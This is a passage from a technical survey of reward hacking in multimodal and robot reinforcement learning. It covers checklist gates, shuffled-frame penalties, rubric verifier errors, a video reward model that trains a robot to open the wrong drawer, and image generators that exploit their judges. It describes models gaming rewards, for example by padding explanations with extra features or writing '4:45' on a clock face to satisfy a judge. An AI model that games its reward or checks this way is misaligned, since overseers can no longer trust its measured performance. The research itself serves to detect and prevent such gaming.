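A list of objects is easy to exploit because any mention counts. A question such as "How many bars are taller than 50?" has one right answer, and extra words don't help. This is the idea behind the perception checklist that Zhang, Qiu and colleagues proposed. GPT-4.1 writes several such questions for each training problem, and the model answers the whole checklist five times. If $\bar R_p$ is the average share it gets right, the advantages on the main problem become

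$$A_i \leftarrow A_i \cdot \min(\bar R_p,\ 0.5)$$

A model that gets 20% of the checklist right learns from the main problem at a fifth of the usual strength. At 50% or above it learns at half strength, and at zero it skips the problem. The checklist answers also earn a separate reward, with a weight of 0.1. The method therefore uses the checklist as both a gate and a reward, although Yao and colleagues cite it as a gate used instead of a reward.

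The checklist raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks to 47.9%, compared with 44.2% for ordinary GRPO. Image-reading errors also fell substantially on the benchmark where GRPO had left them almost unchanged.

The gate rewards the model's ability to read the image, but it doesn't check whether a particular answer used that ability. The model answers the checklist separately from the main problem, so every response to that problem gets the same multiplier. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a correct answer that came from reading the chart.

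In *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) have a model describe an image before answering a question about it. The same model then tries to answer from the description alone, and the description earns a reward if that answer is right. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, this raised the average on eight benchmarks from 50.6% to 52.9% for a 3B model and from 57.4% to 58.8% for a 7B model.

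Zhang, Qiu and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on their own benchmarks. It scored higher with a 3B model (37.2% against 34.8%) but lower with a 7B model (42.1% against 44.2%), so the benefit may depend on the model or the test.

Like the earlier text-only check, this one can reward a description that states a guessed answer. To prevent this, *Seeing with You* (2026), which also trains a model to write descriptions, has a second language model read the question and the description and flag descriptions that give the answer away. This helps only if the second model can tell evidence from an answer, which is hard when the question is just what number a label shows.

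### Penalising answers that survive shuffled frames

Another kind of check needs neither a list nor a judge. If an answer depends on some piece of visual evidence, removing that evidence should change the answer. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, applied this to video by shuffling the frames, which destroys the order of events but leaves every frame intact. The model was Qwen3-VL-8B, and the reward was

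$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda\,a\,s$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the right format, and $s$ is 1 if the model gives the same answer to the shuffled video. The strength of the penalty is $\lambda$. For well-formatted responses, the rewards are:

| Response | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and different when shuffled | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
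| Correct, and the same when shuffled | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Xu tested the trained models on 640 questions about the order of events, each with five options. The last row of the results comes from subtracting the third row from the second:

| Test result | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer when shuffled | 91% | 67% | 48% |
| Correct | 82% | 61% | 55% |
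| Correct, and the same when shuffled | 78% | 47% | 38% |
| Correct, and different when shuffled | 4% | 14% | 17% |

The penalty clearly made answers depend more on frame order, but accuracy fell by 27 points. According to Xu, the shortcut had inflated accuracy and the penalty removed the inflated part. But some of the lost answers were probably legitimate. If someone asks what a child did after picking up a ball, and only one of the five options happens anywhere in the video, a viewer can answer from a single frame, so shuffling the frames wouldn't and shouldn't change the answer.

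The reward itself also encourages wrong answers. At strength 1, a correct answer that survives shuffling earns 0.0 and a wrong one earns 0.1. Suppose the model knows the answer from a single frame and responds in the same way to both versions of the video. If it gives the right answer with probability $p$ each time, its expected reward is

$$(1-p)(p+0.1)$$

The reward is highest when $p$ is 0.45. A model that is always right gets no reward, while one that picks among the five options at random gets 0.24. The model can therefore increase its reward by answering inconsistently on questions it can reliably answer correctly.

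A weaker penalty would avoid this. Below a strength of 0.9, a correct answer always earns more reward than a wrong one, and up to 0.45, the best policy for this model is always to give the right answer. Xu tested only strengths of 0, 1 and 2, so the useful range may be untested.

The timing of the penalty also seems to matter. Without a penalty, the share of unchanged answers stayed between 75% and 78% until about step 16, then rose to about 91% by around step 24. A second run with a different random seed gave almost the same result. Xu then added the penalty at strength 1 for 50 steps, starting from three points in the unpenalised run. The share fell to 60% when the penalty began before the rise and to between 74% and 78% when it began during the rise. When it began after the rise, the share stayed between 78% and 88%.

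Applying the penalty early seems to work better, but the late run started from a higher level and may have needed more than 50 steps. In the main run at strength 1, the share still climbed to 89% before falling to 67%, even with the penalty applied throughout. So an early penalty doesn't reliably prevent the shortcut, though the shortcut can be reversed after it forms. With only one run per penalty setting, it is hard to say how much of the timing effect would recur.

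*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach. Its method makes small changes to the image, resamples part of the reasoning, and gives less weight to responses when the answers disagree. This raised accuracy by up to 7.7 points on six benchmarks. The two approaches are compatible because small changes leave the visual evidence in place, while shuffling is meant to remove it. Using both would also address a gap in Xu's results. A model whose answers change at random looks sensitive to frame order, but its answers would also change after small, harmless edits to the image, which would reveal the randomness.

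### Ranking the reasoning behind correct answers

Xu's problem arose because a correct answer could receive a lower reward than a wrong one. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) avoids this by comparing correct responses only with each other. It addresses responses whose reasoning doesn't support their answer. In one example, the reasoning arrives at −11, but the response gives the correct answer, 10.

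For each question the model writes eight responses, and a rule discards the wrong ones. A language model ranks the remaining $K$ responses by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. A response that beats $b$ others and ties with $c$ gets the score

$$s = \frac{b + c/2}{K-1}$$

The final reward is 1 plus this score minus the group's average. Suppose four responses are correct, and the judge ranks A first, B and C tied, and D last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. D earns a full point less than A for its poor reasoning, but still more than a wrong answer, which earns 0.

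Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in four ways and tested each version on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. Their main measure counts an answer only if it is correct and agrees with the reasoning:

| Training | Correct | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Final-answer reward | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Plus a visual model that scores each step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Plus a judge that scores each response alone | 53.8% | 52.3% |
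| Plus a judge that ranks correct responses | 55.9% | 54.7% |

With the final-answer reward alone, the model became more accurate but no more trustworthy by this measure. The share of all responses with inconsistent reasoning rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Ranking raised the stricter score by 7.3 points, well outside the margin of error of about 2.8 points. Most of that gain came from better consistency, since accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

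The ranking judge, gpt-oss-20b, reads only text. The visual step scorer receives the image and still did worse, perhaps because it is a smaller model, or because the trained model's responses drifted away from the kind it had learned to score, as Jia and colleagues suggest. So these results support checking the reasoning, but we can't learn much from them about checking visual evidence. If a response misreads a bar as 40 and reasons carefully from there, a judge that can't see the image would find it consistent.

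### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, usually with a weight for each. Developers use rubrics when no single answer is correct, and some now apply them to visual reasoning. *Genesis* (2026), for example, scores reasoning steps for completeness, consistency and logical validity, which includes whether a step follows from the visual evidence. It adds rewards for the format and the final answer.

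Mahmoud and colleagues, whose work on medical and science questions appeared earlier, studied two ways in which rubric rewards fail. The first is that the verifier applies the rubric wrongly. They classified 53,447 such mistakes and found three common types:

- **Partial matches (36%):** A criterion asks for two things, and the verifier accepts one.
- **Unstated content (35%):** The verifier gives credit for something the response only implies.
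- **Loose matches (29%):** The response is on the right topic but doesn't make the required claim.

The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end of training.

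The second failure remains even if the verifier applies every criterion correctly, because the rubric can omit things that matter. Three strong judges using the rubric preferred the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the original model on 85.8% of questions, but without a rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

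The likely cause is the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to whether a response included certain things and less than 9% to whether it was correct or left something out. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer could be wrong or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and changing the weights would test the explanation.

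Keyword R3 has much the same imbalance. It rewards naming objects and does not penalise naming irrelevant ones if they are on the list. A visual rubric with criteria such as "mentions the traffic light" would have the same problem. "Says the light is red" is a better criterion, and penalising any false claim about the picture would be better still, though that requires a judge that can recognise false claims.

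### Which flaws will a model exploit?

Every verifier has flaws, so it would help to know in advance which ones matter. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared several flawed verifiers on a task where software can calculate the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that affected the decision, such as the user's role.

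One lenient verifier rewarded explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision, without penalizing extra ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and late in training a typical one cited eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. With an exact verifier, the true score rose to between 0.84 and 0.91. A second lenient verifier, which rewarded covering the relevant features, also led to padding.

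Among verifiers equally likely to rank a worse explanation above a better one, those that scored explanations too low did less damage, by a factor of about 2.3 in the main experiments, with a wide margin of error. But one that misread each feature 15% of the time still left the model below where it started, at 0.68 in one run and 0.65 in another. An out-of-date verifier that was too strict but mostly kept explanations in the right order did no clear harm, and neither did the one language-model judge tested.

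When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment with other models and software, the damage appeared in all ten runs but was less than half as large. They recommend that a reward for citing relevant things also penalise citing irrelevant ones. R3 penalises unsupported words, but it doesn't penalise mentioning an object that is on the list but irrelevant to the question.

A flaw also has to come up before training can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first exploited flaw from

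$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times F$$

where $N$ is the number of responses in each training step, $p$ is how often the starting model produces that kind of bad response, and $F$ is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a flaw that the model hits 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model hits only 0.3% of the time earns about 0.7, so the first is the greater immediate risk.

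The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with several judges. The model exploited a judge's flaws in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it started with the flaw that had the highest exposure. The flaw the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six. Exposure predicts only which flaw the model exploits first, and in some runs a flaw with a higher acceptance rate later became the main exploit.

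The model exploited flaws only on hard problems, where rewards were rarer and an accepted trick received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy ones. The researchers had planted the bad responses during fine-tuning because the original model almost never produced them. Without this planting, the model did not exploit any flaw within 300 steps.

The flaw in Keyword R3 is probably much easier for a model to find than those. Vision-language models routinely name objects when they describe a picture, so no one would need to plant the behaviour, and the reward gives credit for every object named from its list. Yao and colleagues could have estimated the risk before training by sampling responses from the SFT baseline, adding a few irrelevant objects from the list to each, and counting how often the reward went up.

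## Reward models that look at images

A reward model that receives the image can detect mistakes that word matching misses, but it doesn't eliminate reward hacking. For copying charts and tables, a model trained to list visual differences worked better as a reward than cruder scores. In robotics, training against reward models that score video made a robot act on the wrong object more often. Its success rate also rose, so the usual checks would have missed the failure.

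### Copying charts and tables

Some models turn a picture of a chart, table or drawing into code that reproduces it. Software can run the code and compare the new picture with the original, which serves as an exact reference. In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared three rewards for this task. TEDS compares the text and structure of a generated table with a reference version, without drawing either. DINO similarity uses a vision encoder to compare the two pictures and returns a single number. The third reward, Visual-ERM, is an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model trained to list the differences between the pictures.

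TEDS and DINO can both give high scores to copies that are visibly wrong. One copied table scored 0.92 out of 1 on TEDS despite wrong numbers and header errors. One copied chart had a DINO similarity above 0.99 even though its colour bar, y-axis and bubble positions were wrong. Encoders like DINO learn to ignore small shifts, which helps with recognising objects but not with reading charts. *UniCoder* (2026) warns that a chart with wrong data points or labels can still get a high similarity score for its colours and layout.

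Visual-ERM gives each difference a severity from 1 to 3. If $S$ is the total for one copy and $S_{max}$ is the largest total in the batch, code that runs earns

$$r = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{S}{S_{max}}\right)$$

If the worst copy in a batch has a total severity of 12, a copy with a total of 3 gets a reward of 1.75. A drawback of adding up severities is that three slightly wrong shades of colour lower the reward as much as one reversed trend.

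The researchers used each reward to train Qwen3-VL-8B on charts and tables. For vector drawings they started from VinciCoder, a model already fine-tuned for such work. These are the average benchmark scores:

| Reward in training | Charts | Tables | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| TEDS | – | 74.8 | – |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 | 86.3 |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 | 91.6 |

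Training with TEDS or DINO lowered the model's average score on tables. With TEDS, the average fell mainly because edit distance, a count of the text changes needed to match the reference, got about 8 points worse. Edit distance can penalise a correct table written in different markup, so part of that decline may be harmless. But TEDS itself rose by 0.3 points on each of the two benchmarks that report it, and the score on a third benchmark rose by 3.3.

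On charts, DINO similarity gained 6.5 points and Visual-ERM gained 8.4, so the chart results don't support the "necessary" part of Liu and colleagues' conclusion that detailed visual feedback is "both necessary and sufficient" for this kind of training. Both gains probably came partly from code that ran without errors more often. When training started from VinciCoder instead, DINO's gain on charts was only about half of Visual-ERM's. A crude visual score can therefore be useful where overall appearance carries much of the information, but it seriously harmed performance on tables, where small pieces of text matter most.

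Visual-ERM is an imperfect judge. On 1,335 pairs of images with expert-checked lists of differences, it had an F1 score of 42.1 out of 100, compared with 29.5 for Qwen3-VL-235B, which Yao and colleagues used as both a judge and the oracle. The F1 score combines the share of reported differences that are real with the share of real differences that the model reports. Visual-ERM still improved performance on all three tasks, which fits the view that an imperfect verifier can be good enough when its errors are hard to exploit.

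### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

A robot's reward model usually has no picture of the correct result to compare with, so it has to judge from video whether the robot followed an instruction. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used a vision-language model to judge a simulated nut-assembly task. The judge often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The researchers reduced these false positives by refining the judge's instructions on a few demonstrations before training.

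A developer who measured real success would soon notice that failure. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that is harder to notice because the robot also gets better at its task. In the simulation, a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The reward model, Robometer, receives eight video frames and the instruction, and estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded.

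The researchers sorted the outcomes using the simulator's measurements, which Robometer did not receive. In a success, the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. In a wrong-object failure, the middle drawer ends less than 54 mm open and the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open.

Before reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed under three rewards, in percentage points:

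| Reward in training | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's measurement of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures both rose in all five runs that used Robometer as the reward model. With the simulator's measurement as the reward, success rose at least as much, but the change in wrong-object failures was within its margin of error of 3.6 points. The task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same with both rewards, so the reward model caused the extra failures.

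In a separate study by Luo and colleagues, with a different starting policy and drawer layout, training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. The study compared each test episode before and after training, so it could count new failures directly, which Yao and colleagues' measures don't allow. Most new wrong-object failures came from episodes that had previously failed in other ways. Over 2,560 pairs of episodes, 302 of these other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Changes between success and wrong-object failure nearly cancelled out, with 45 successes becoming wrong-object failures and 50 wrong-object failures becoming successes. Some of the changes would have happened by chance, but wrong-object failures still rose by 5.3 points relative to training with a ground-truth reward.

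The effect carried over to a physical robot. The researchers ran the original policy and the simulation-trained ones on a Franka Research 3 arm, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the original policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measurement. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measurement, but there were too few trials to be confident in either increase.

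### Why good overall accuracy hid the failure

Developers often test a reward model by checking whether successes score higher than failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect reward model has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

On the original policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. But it was 0.914 for successes against other failures and only 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

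$$A_{all} = \lambda A_{wrong} + (1-\lambda)A_{other}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. There were 72 of these among 424 failures, so $\lambda$ is 0.17 and

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Robometer could barely tell the right drawer from the wrong one, but the overall AUROC did not reflect this because most failures were easy to recognise, as the robot had achieved very little. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

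Robometer used both the video and the instruction, but it ignored part of the instruction. When the researchers rescored existing videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero. But with the instruction "open the top drawer", videos in which the robot opened the middle drawer scored higher on average (0.75) than those in which it opened the top one (0.60).

Other reward models make too little use of the image. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that multimodal reward models can learn text-only shortcuts that work on data similar to their training data but fail on different data. Giving a reward model the image and the instruction therefore doesn't guarantee that its score depends on the relevant details of either.

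### Which outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the mathematics of the KL penalty, which holds a model close to its starting point. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best possible policy then gives each episode $\tau$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

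Episodes with higher rewards become more common, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the effect stronger. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all the episodes it can replace, even if it doesn't score higher than success.

In the drawer task, the average Robometer score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all episodes, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. Treating these averages as fixed rewards gives a simple example:

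| Outcome | Reward | At the start | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 61% | 96% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 37% | 4% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 2% | 0% |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both replace the low-scoring failures. When $\beta$ reaches 0.1, few low-scoring failures remain and the average reward is about 0.62. Wrong-object failures now score slightly below this average, so stronger optimisation replaces them with successes.

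That recovery depends on successes scoring higher than failures. But with the starting policy from the study of paired episodes, wrong-object failures averaged 0.70 and successes 0.63. Luo and colleagues also ran a more restricted experiment, in which training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that determine the robot's movements. In two GRPO runs with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. This is the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which real performance gets worse.

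The formula is only approximate for the main experiments, because full training can also create behaviour that the starting policy never showed. The researchers applied it to the 512 original episodes, choosing $\beta$ to match the rise in reward that training achieved. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, while the average increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula is therefore more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size.

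### Predictions made before training

The rule needs only episodes from the starting policy, so a developer can apply it before training. The developer runs that policy, labels the outcomes, scores them with the reward model and compares the average scores. This took 120 to 512 episodes in these studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The predicted direction was right in all nine main studies, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions before training.

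The most informative tests used another task, in which the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube largely by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target. When the decoy was near-red, Robometer scored a stacked cube higher if it came from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy. The researchers therefore expected the robot to stack the decoy more often only when a near-red decoy was always in that position.

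| Position of the target | Decoy | Predicted rise in decoy stacking? | Decoy stacked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No | 18% → 0% |

In the third setup, the policy chose one position for both decoys. Robometer scored blue decoys so low that the first position was better overall.

These are strong results for a simple rule, but using it requires judging which outcomes compete. When the target was in the second position, decoy stacks averaged about 0.52, below target stacks at 0.73 but above the average of 0.34 for all episodes. Comparing decoy stacks with all episodes, as in the drawer task, would have led to the wrong prediction that they would increase. Luo and colleagues could choose the right comparison because they had studied how the starting policy picked its cube. Choosing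 it may be harder for a model that writes free-form answers. The check also covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

### Putting the other objects back

The researchers fixed this by removing the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated episode, software puts every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, renders the frames again and scores them with the same Robometer model. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer where it started, so the episode no longer looks like progress. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

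With this reward, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as with the simulator's measurement. In the cube placement where decoy stacking had risen to 69%, this reward reduced it to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training.

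Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, did much worse. In the drawer task, 85 of the original 88 successes involved moving another drawer that far, and training under the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore and change the scene, so developers can't use it directly when a robot trains in the real world. It also hides side effects. If a robot knocked over a glass while opening a drawer, the software would stand the glass up again before Robometer scored the video. Developers can instead train a separate success classifier, but this requires labelled episodes. In the study with the other starting policy, the classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures.

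### Rewards for generated images

Reward models have similar blind spots when the model being trained produces the image. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with rewards based on human preference, detection of the requested objects and how well the image matched the prompt. Each reward improved the measures most closely related to it and worsened some others. The preference reward, for instance, led to oversaturated colours.

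No reward removed artifacts such as duplicated limbs and distorted objects. The researchers tested eight existing reward models on 202 image pairs, each with one clean image and one containing artifacts. The models favoured the clean image only 39% to 68% of the time, counting ties as half. A vision-language model whose instructions were tuned to detect artifacts scored 80%.

Combining rewards partly helped. On a benchmark that GPT-4o scores from 0 to 1, the 7-billion-parameter generator started at 0.469. Training on the preference reward alone lowered its score to 0.451, while adding the object detector raised it to 0.516. Adding the artifact detector raised it further to 0.523, mostly by improving realism. At 1 billion parameters, every reward raised the overall score, so even a flawed reward could help a weak generator.

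Image generators can also learn to exploit an artifact detector. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses detectors for known hacks only as vetoes. For example, if a detector finds unrequested garbled text, the image loses any positive preference reward, but an image without such text gets no extra reward. With this and several other changes, the generator FLUX.2-dev gained 69 Elo points in blind votes by users, equivalent to beating the original about 60% of the time. This result doesn't show how much the vetoes contributed. The votes also came from the same platform as the preference model's training data, so they are not a fully independent test.

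### Choosing among candidates

Reward hacking can occur without training, when a system generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) describes a search for an image of an analog clock showing 4:45, with a vision-language model as the judge. The search found an image with "4:45" written on the clock face, and the judge gave it a high score. Splitting the judge's question into several simpler ones made such exploits less likely to work.

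*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same risk in choosing robot actions, using a physics simulator with planted errors as the verifier. Across 60 test cases, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, while a perfect verifier reached 49.8%. In one group of tasks, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

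## Changing the training task so that the image is needed

Developers can also keep the reward the same and choose training questions that a model can rarely answer by guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* is the most thorough test of this idea. A model trained on specially drawn plots with an ordinary final-answer reward became about twice as accurate at finding the right point in a crowded plot. Training on the same questions without the plots produced almost no improvement. Similar methods have worked with photographs and videos, but they suit questions with exact answers better than open-ended ones.

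### What ordinary geometry training improved

The researchers first measured how much a model learns from ordinary training images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K for 100 steps in four versions, which differed only in what came with each question. They then tested every version on 601 new problems with the real diagrams. The figures are averages of three runs:

| What came with the training questions | Accuracy | Share of the real-diagram gain |
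|---|---|---|
| (No training) | 17.5% | – |
| Real diagram | 41.3% | 100% |
| Written caption | 34.6% | 72% |
| Nothing | 31.2% | 57% |
| Gray canvas | 29.9% | 52% |

Training a 7B model on gray canvases gave 78% of the gain. Learning to give readable answers explains only part of this. The untrained 3B model gave no readable answer to 104 of the problems, but on the other 497, training on gray canvases still produced 51% of the gain.

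A separate test on coordinate plots measured which visual skills had improved. When an arrow marked the point to read, the 3B model's score rose by 14.3 points after training with real diagrams and by 13.8 after training with gray canvases. When the question only named the point, so that the model had to find it first, the score rose by 1.8 points with real diagrams and fell by 2.8 with gray canvases. The model had therefore learned little about finding things from the real diagrams.

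Longer training made this worse. In two runs of 400 steps, always with real diagrams, the results were:

| Step | Geometry accuracy | Named-point score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% and 42.8% | 47.7% and 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% and 49.6% | 45.0% and 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6% and 45.3% | 40.7% and 41.3% |

By the end, the model was far better at geometry than when it started but slightly worse at locating a named point. The decline exceeds the margin of error in both runs. Its cause is uncertain because these runs also trained the vision encoder and used a different reward and a different selection of problems. The 7B model's named-point score rose by 3.5 points after 100 steps of ordinary training, so a decline is not inevitable.

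### One question, two pictures

The remedy uses pairs of plots that differ in one fact. In one pair, the first plot has eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second plot, K8 is at (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, so the answer to the same question is now 6.

The named-point test uses similar pairs and gives credit only when the model gets both pictures right. Let $C_{j,a}$ and $C_{j,b}$ be 1 for a correct answer to the first and second picture of pair $j$, and 0 for a wrong one. Over $N$ pairs,

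$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

A model that ignores the picture and always gives its most likely answer will give the same answer twice for the K8 pair, so it scores zero. If it instead picks answers at random, it can get both right at most a quarter of the time, which happens when it chooses −1 and 6 equally often.

The training reward scored each response separately instead of using pair accuracy, with half the credit for a correct answer and half for the right format. Guessing would earn little of the credit for correctness, because there were 14 possible coordinates in the plots and any fixed answer would be right only about 7% of the time.

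The researchers generated 720 pairs of plots with 8 or 12 points. In a third of the pairs, the described point moved, as K8 did. In another third, a different point came to fit the description, and in the rest the answer stayed the same. Each picture had two training questions, one about the described point's coordinate and one about its label, for 2,880 questions in total.

### Checking that the picture is needed and the task learnable

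To check a set of questions before training, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each question with its picture and 16 without. If $b_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of correct responses to question $i$ with and without the picture, the picture's contribution is

$$\Delta q_i = b_i - q_i$$

The first condition is that $\Delta q_i$ is positive. The second is that $b_i$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so that GRPO can get groups with mixed results. If each response is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is mixed with probability

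$$P_{mix} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With groups of five, as in this study, a model that is right 20% of the time produces a mixed group 67% of the time. At 90% accuracy, that falls to 41%, so a question becomes less useful as the model masters it.

About 93% of the constructed questions met both conditions. Without the pictures, the untrained model answered correctly only 0.3% of the time. When given a gray canvas, it answered 0, which was never a correct coordinate, so it had not found even the best fixed guess.

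### What the model learned

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these questions with standard GRPO and tested it on new plots with 20 points, more than in any training plot. Its accuracy at finding the described point and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. A second run with a different random seed reached 89.5%. The trained model got every question wrong when gray canvases replaced the test plots. The vision encoder was frozen throughout, so the model had learned to use the same visual information better.

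Two controls show where the improvement came from. One replaced the training plots with gray canvases. The other kept the plots and added a caption, written by a larger model that had not seen the question. The untrained model could answer 58% of questions about 8-point plots and 44.5% of those about 12-point plots from such captions alone. The table shows averages of three runs after 30 steps:

| Training input | Correct in training by step 30 | Described point, 20-point plots | Named-point pairs |
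|---|---|---|---|
| (No training) | – | 42.5% | 76.8% |
| Plots | 97–99% | 74.8% | 90.7% |
| Plots with captions | 97–99% | 54.5% | 81.1% |
| Gray canvases | 2–5% | 39.5% | 77.2% |

The gray-canvas result shows that the skill did not come from the questions alone, but that model received almost no reward for correct answers, so it had little to learn from except the format. The caption result is more informative because that model received as much reward as the one trained on plots alone. It improved by only 12.0 points at finding the described point, compared with 32.3 for the model trained on plots alone.

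The captioned model also lacked its usual text during this test. With captions supplied, it scored between 61% and 65.5%, still below the 73% scored by the lowest run without captions. This doesn't completely settle the question, because captions of 20-point plots rarely contained enough information to answer the task's question.

A developer could not have distinguished these two models by their final training rewards. The reward also did not show when learning was complete. It passed 97% of its maximum by step 13, but accuracy on new plots with 12 and 20 points kept rising until step 75.

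### How far the skill carries over

After 100 steps, the model's score on the separate named-point test rose from 76.8% to 94.8%, although the training questions described points without naming them. Scores for reading marked points in another plot style and for reading tables rose by at most 5.3 percentage points, but the table score was already above 99%. An earlier set of paired training questions improved the reading of marked points but not the finding of named ones, so pairing alone doesn't guarantee that the model learns the intended skill.

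Training only on plots also damaged other abilities. The researchers mixed the plots with ordinary visual questions from ViRL39K and kept the total amount of training the same:

| Share of plots in training | Gain in finding the described point | New ViRL39K questions | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No training) | – | 50.9% | 53.6% |
| None | −1.0 | 54.8% | – |
| One third | +27.5 | 51.9% | 54.7% |
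| Two thirds | +27.0 | 52.2% | – |
| All | +33.0 | 41.9% | 45.7% |

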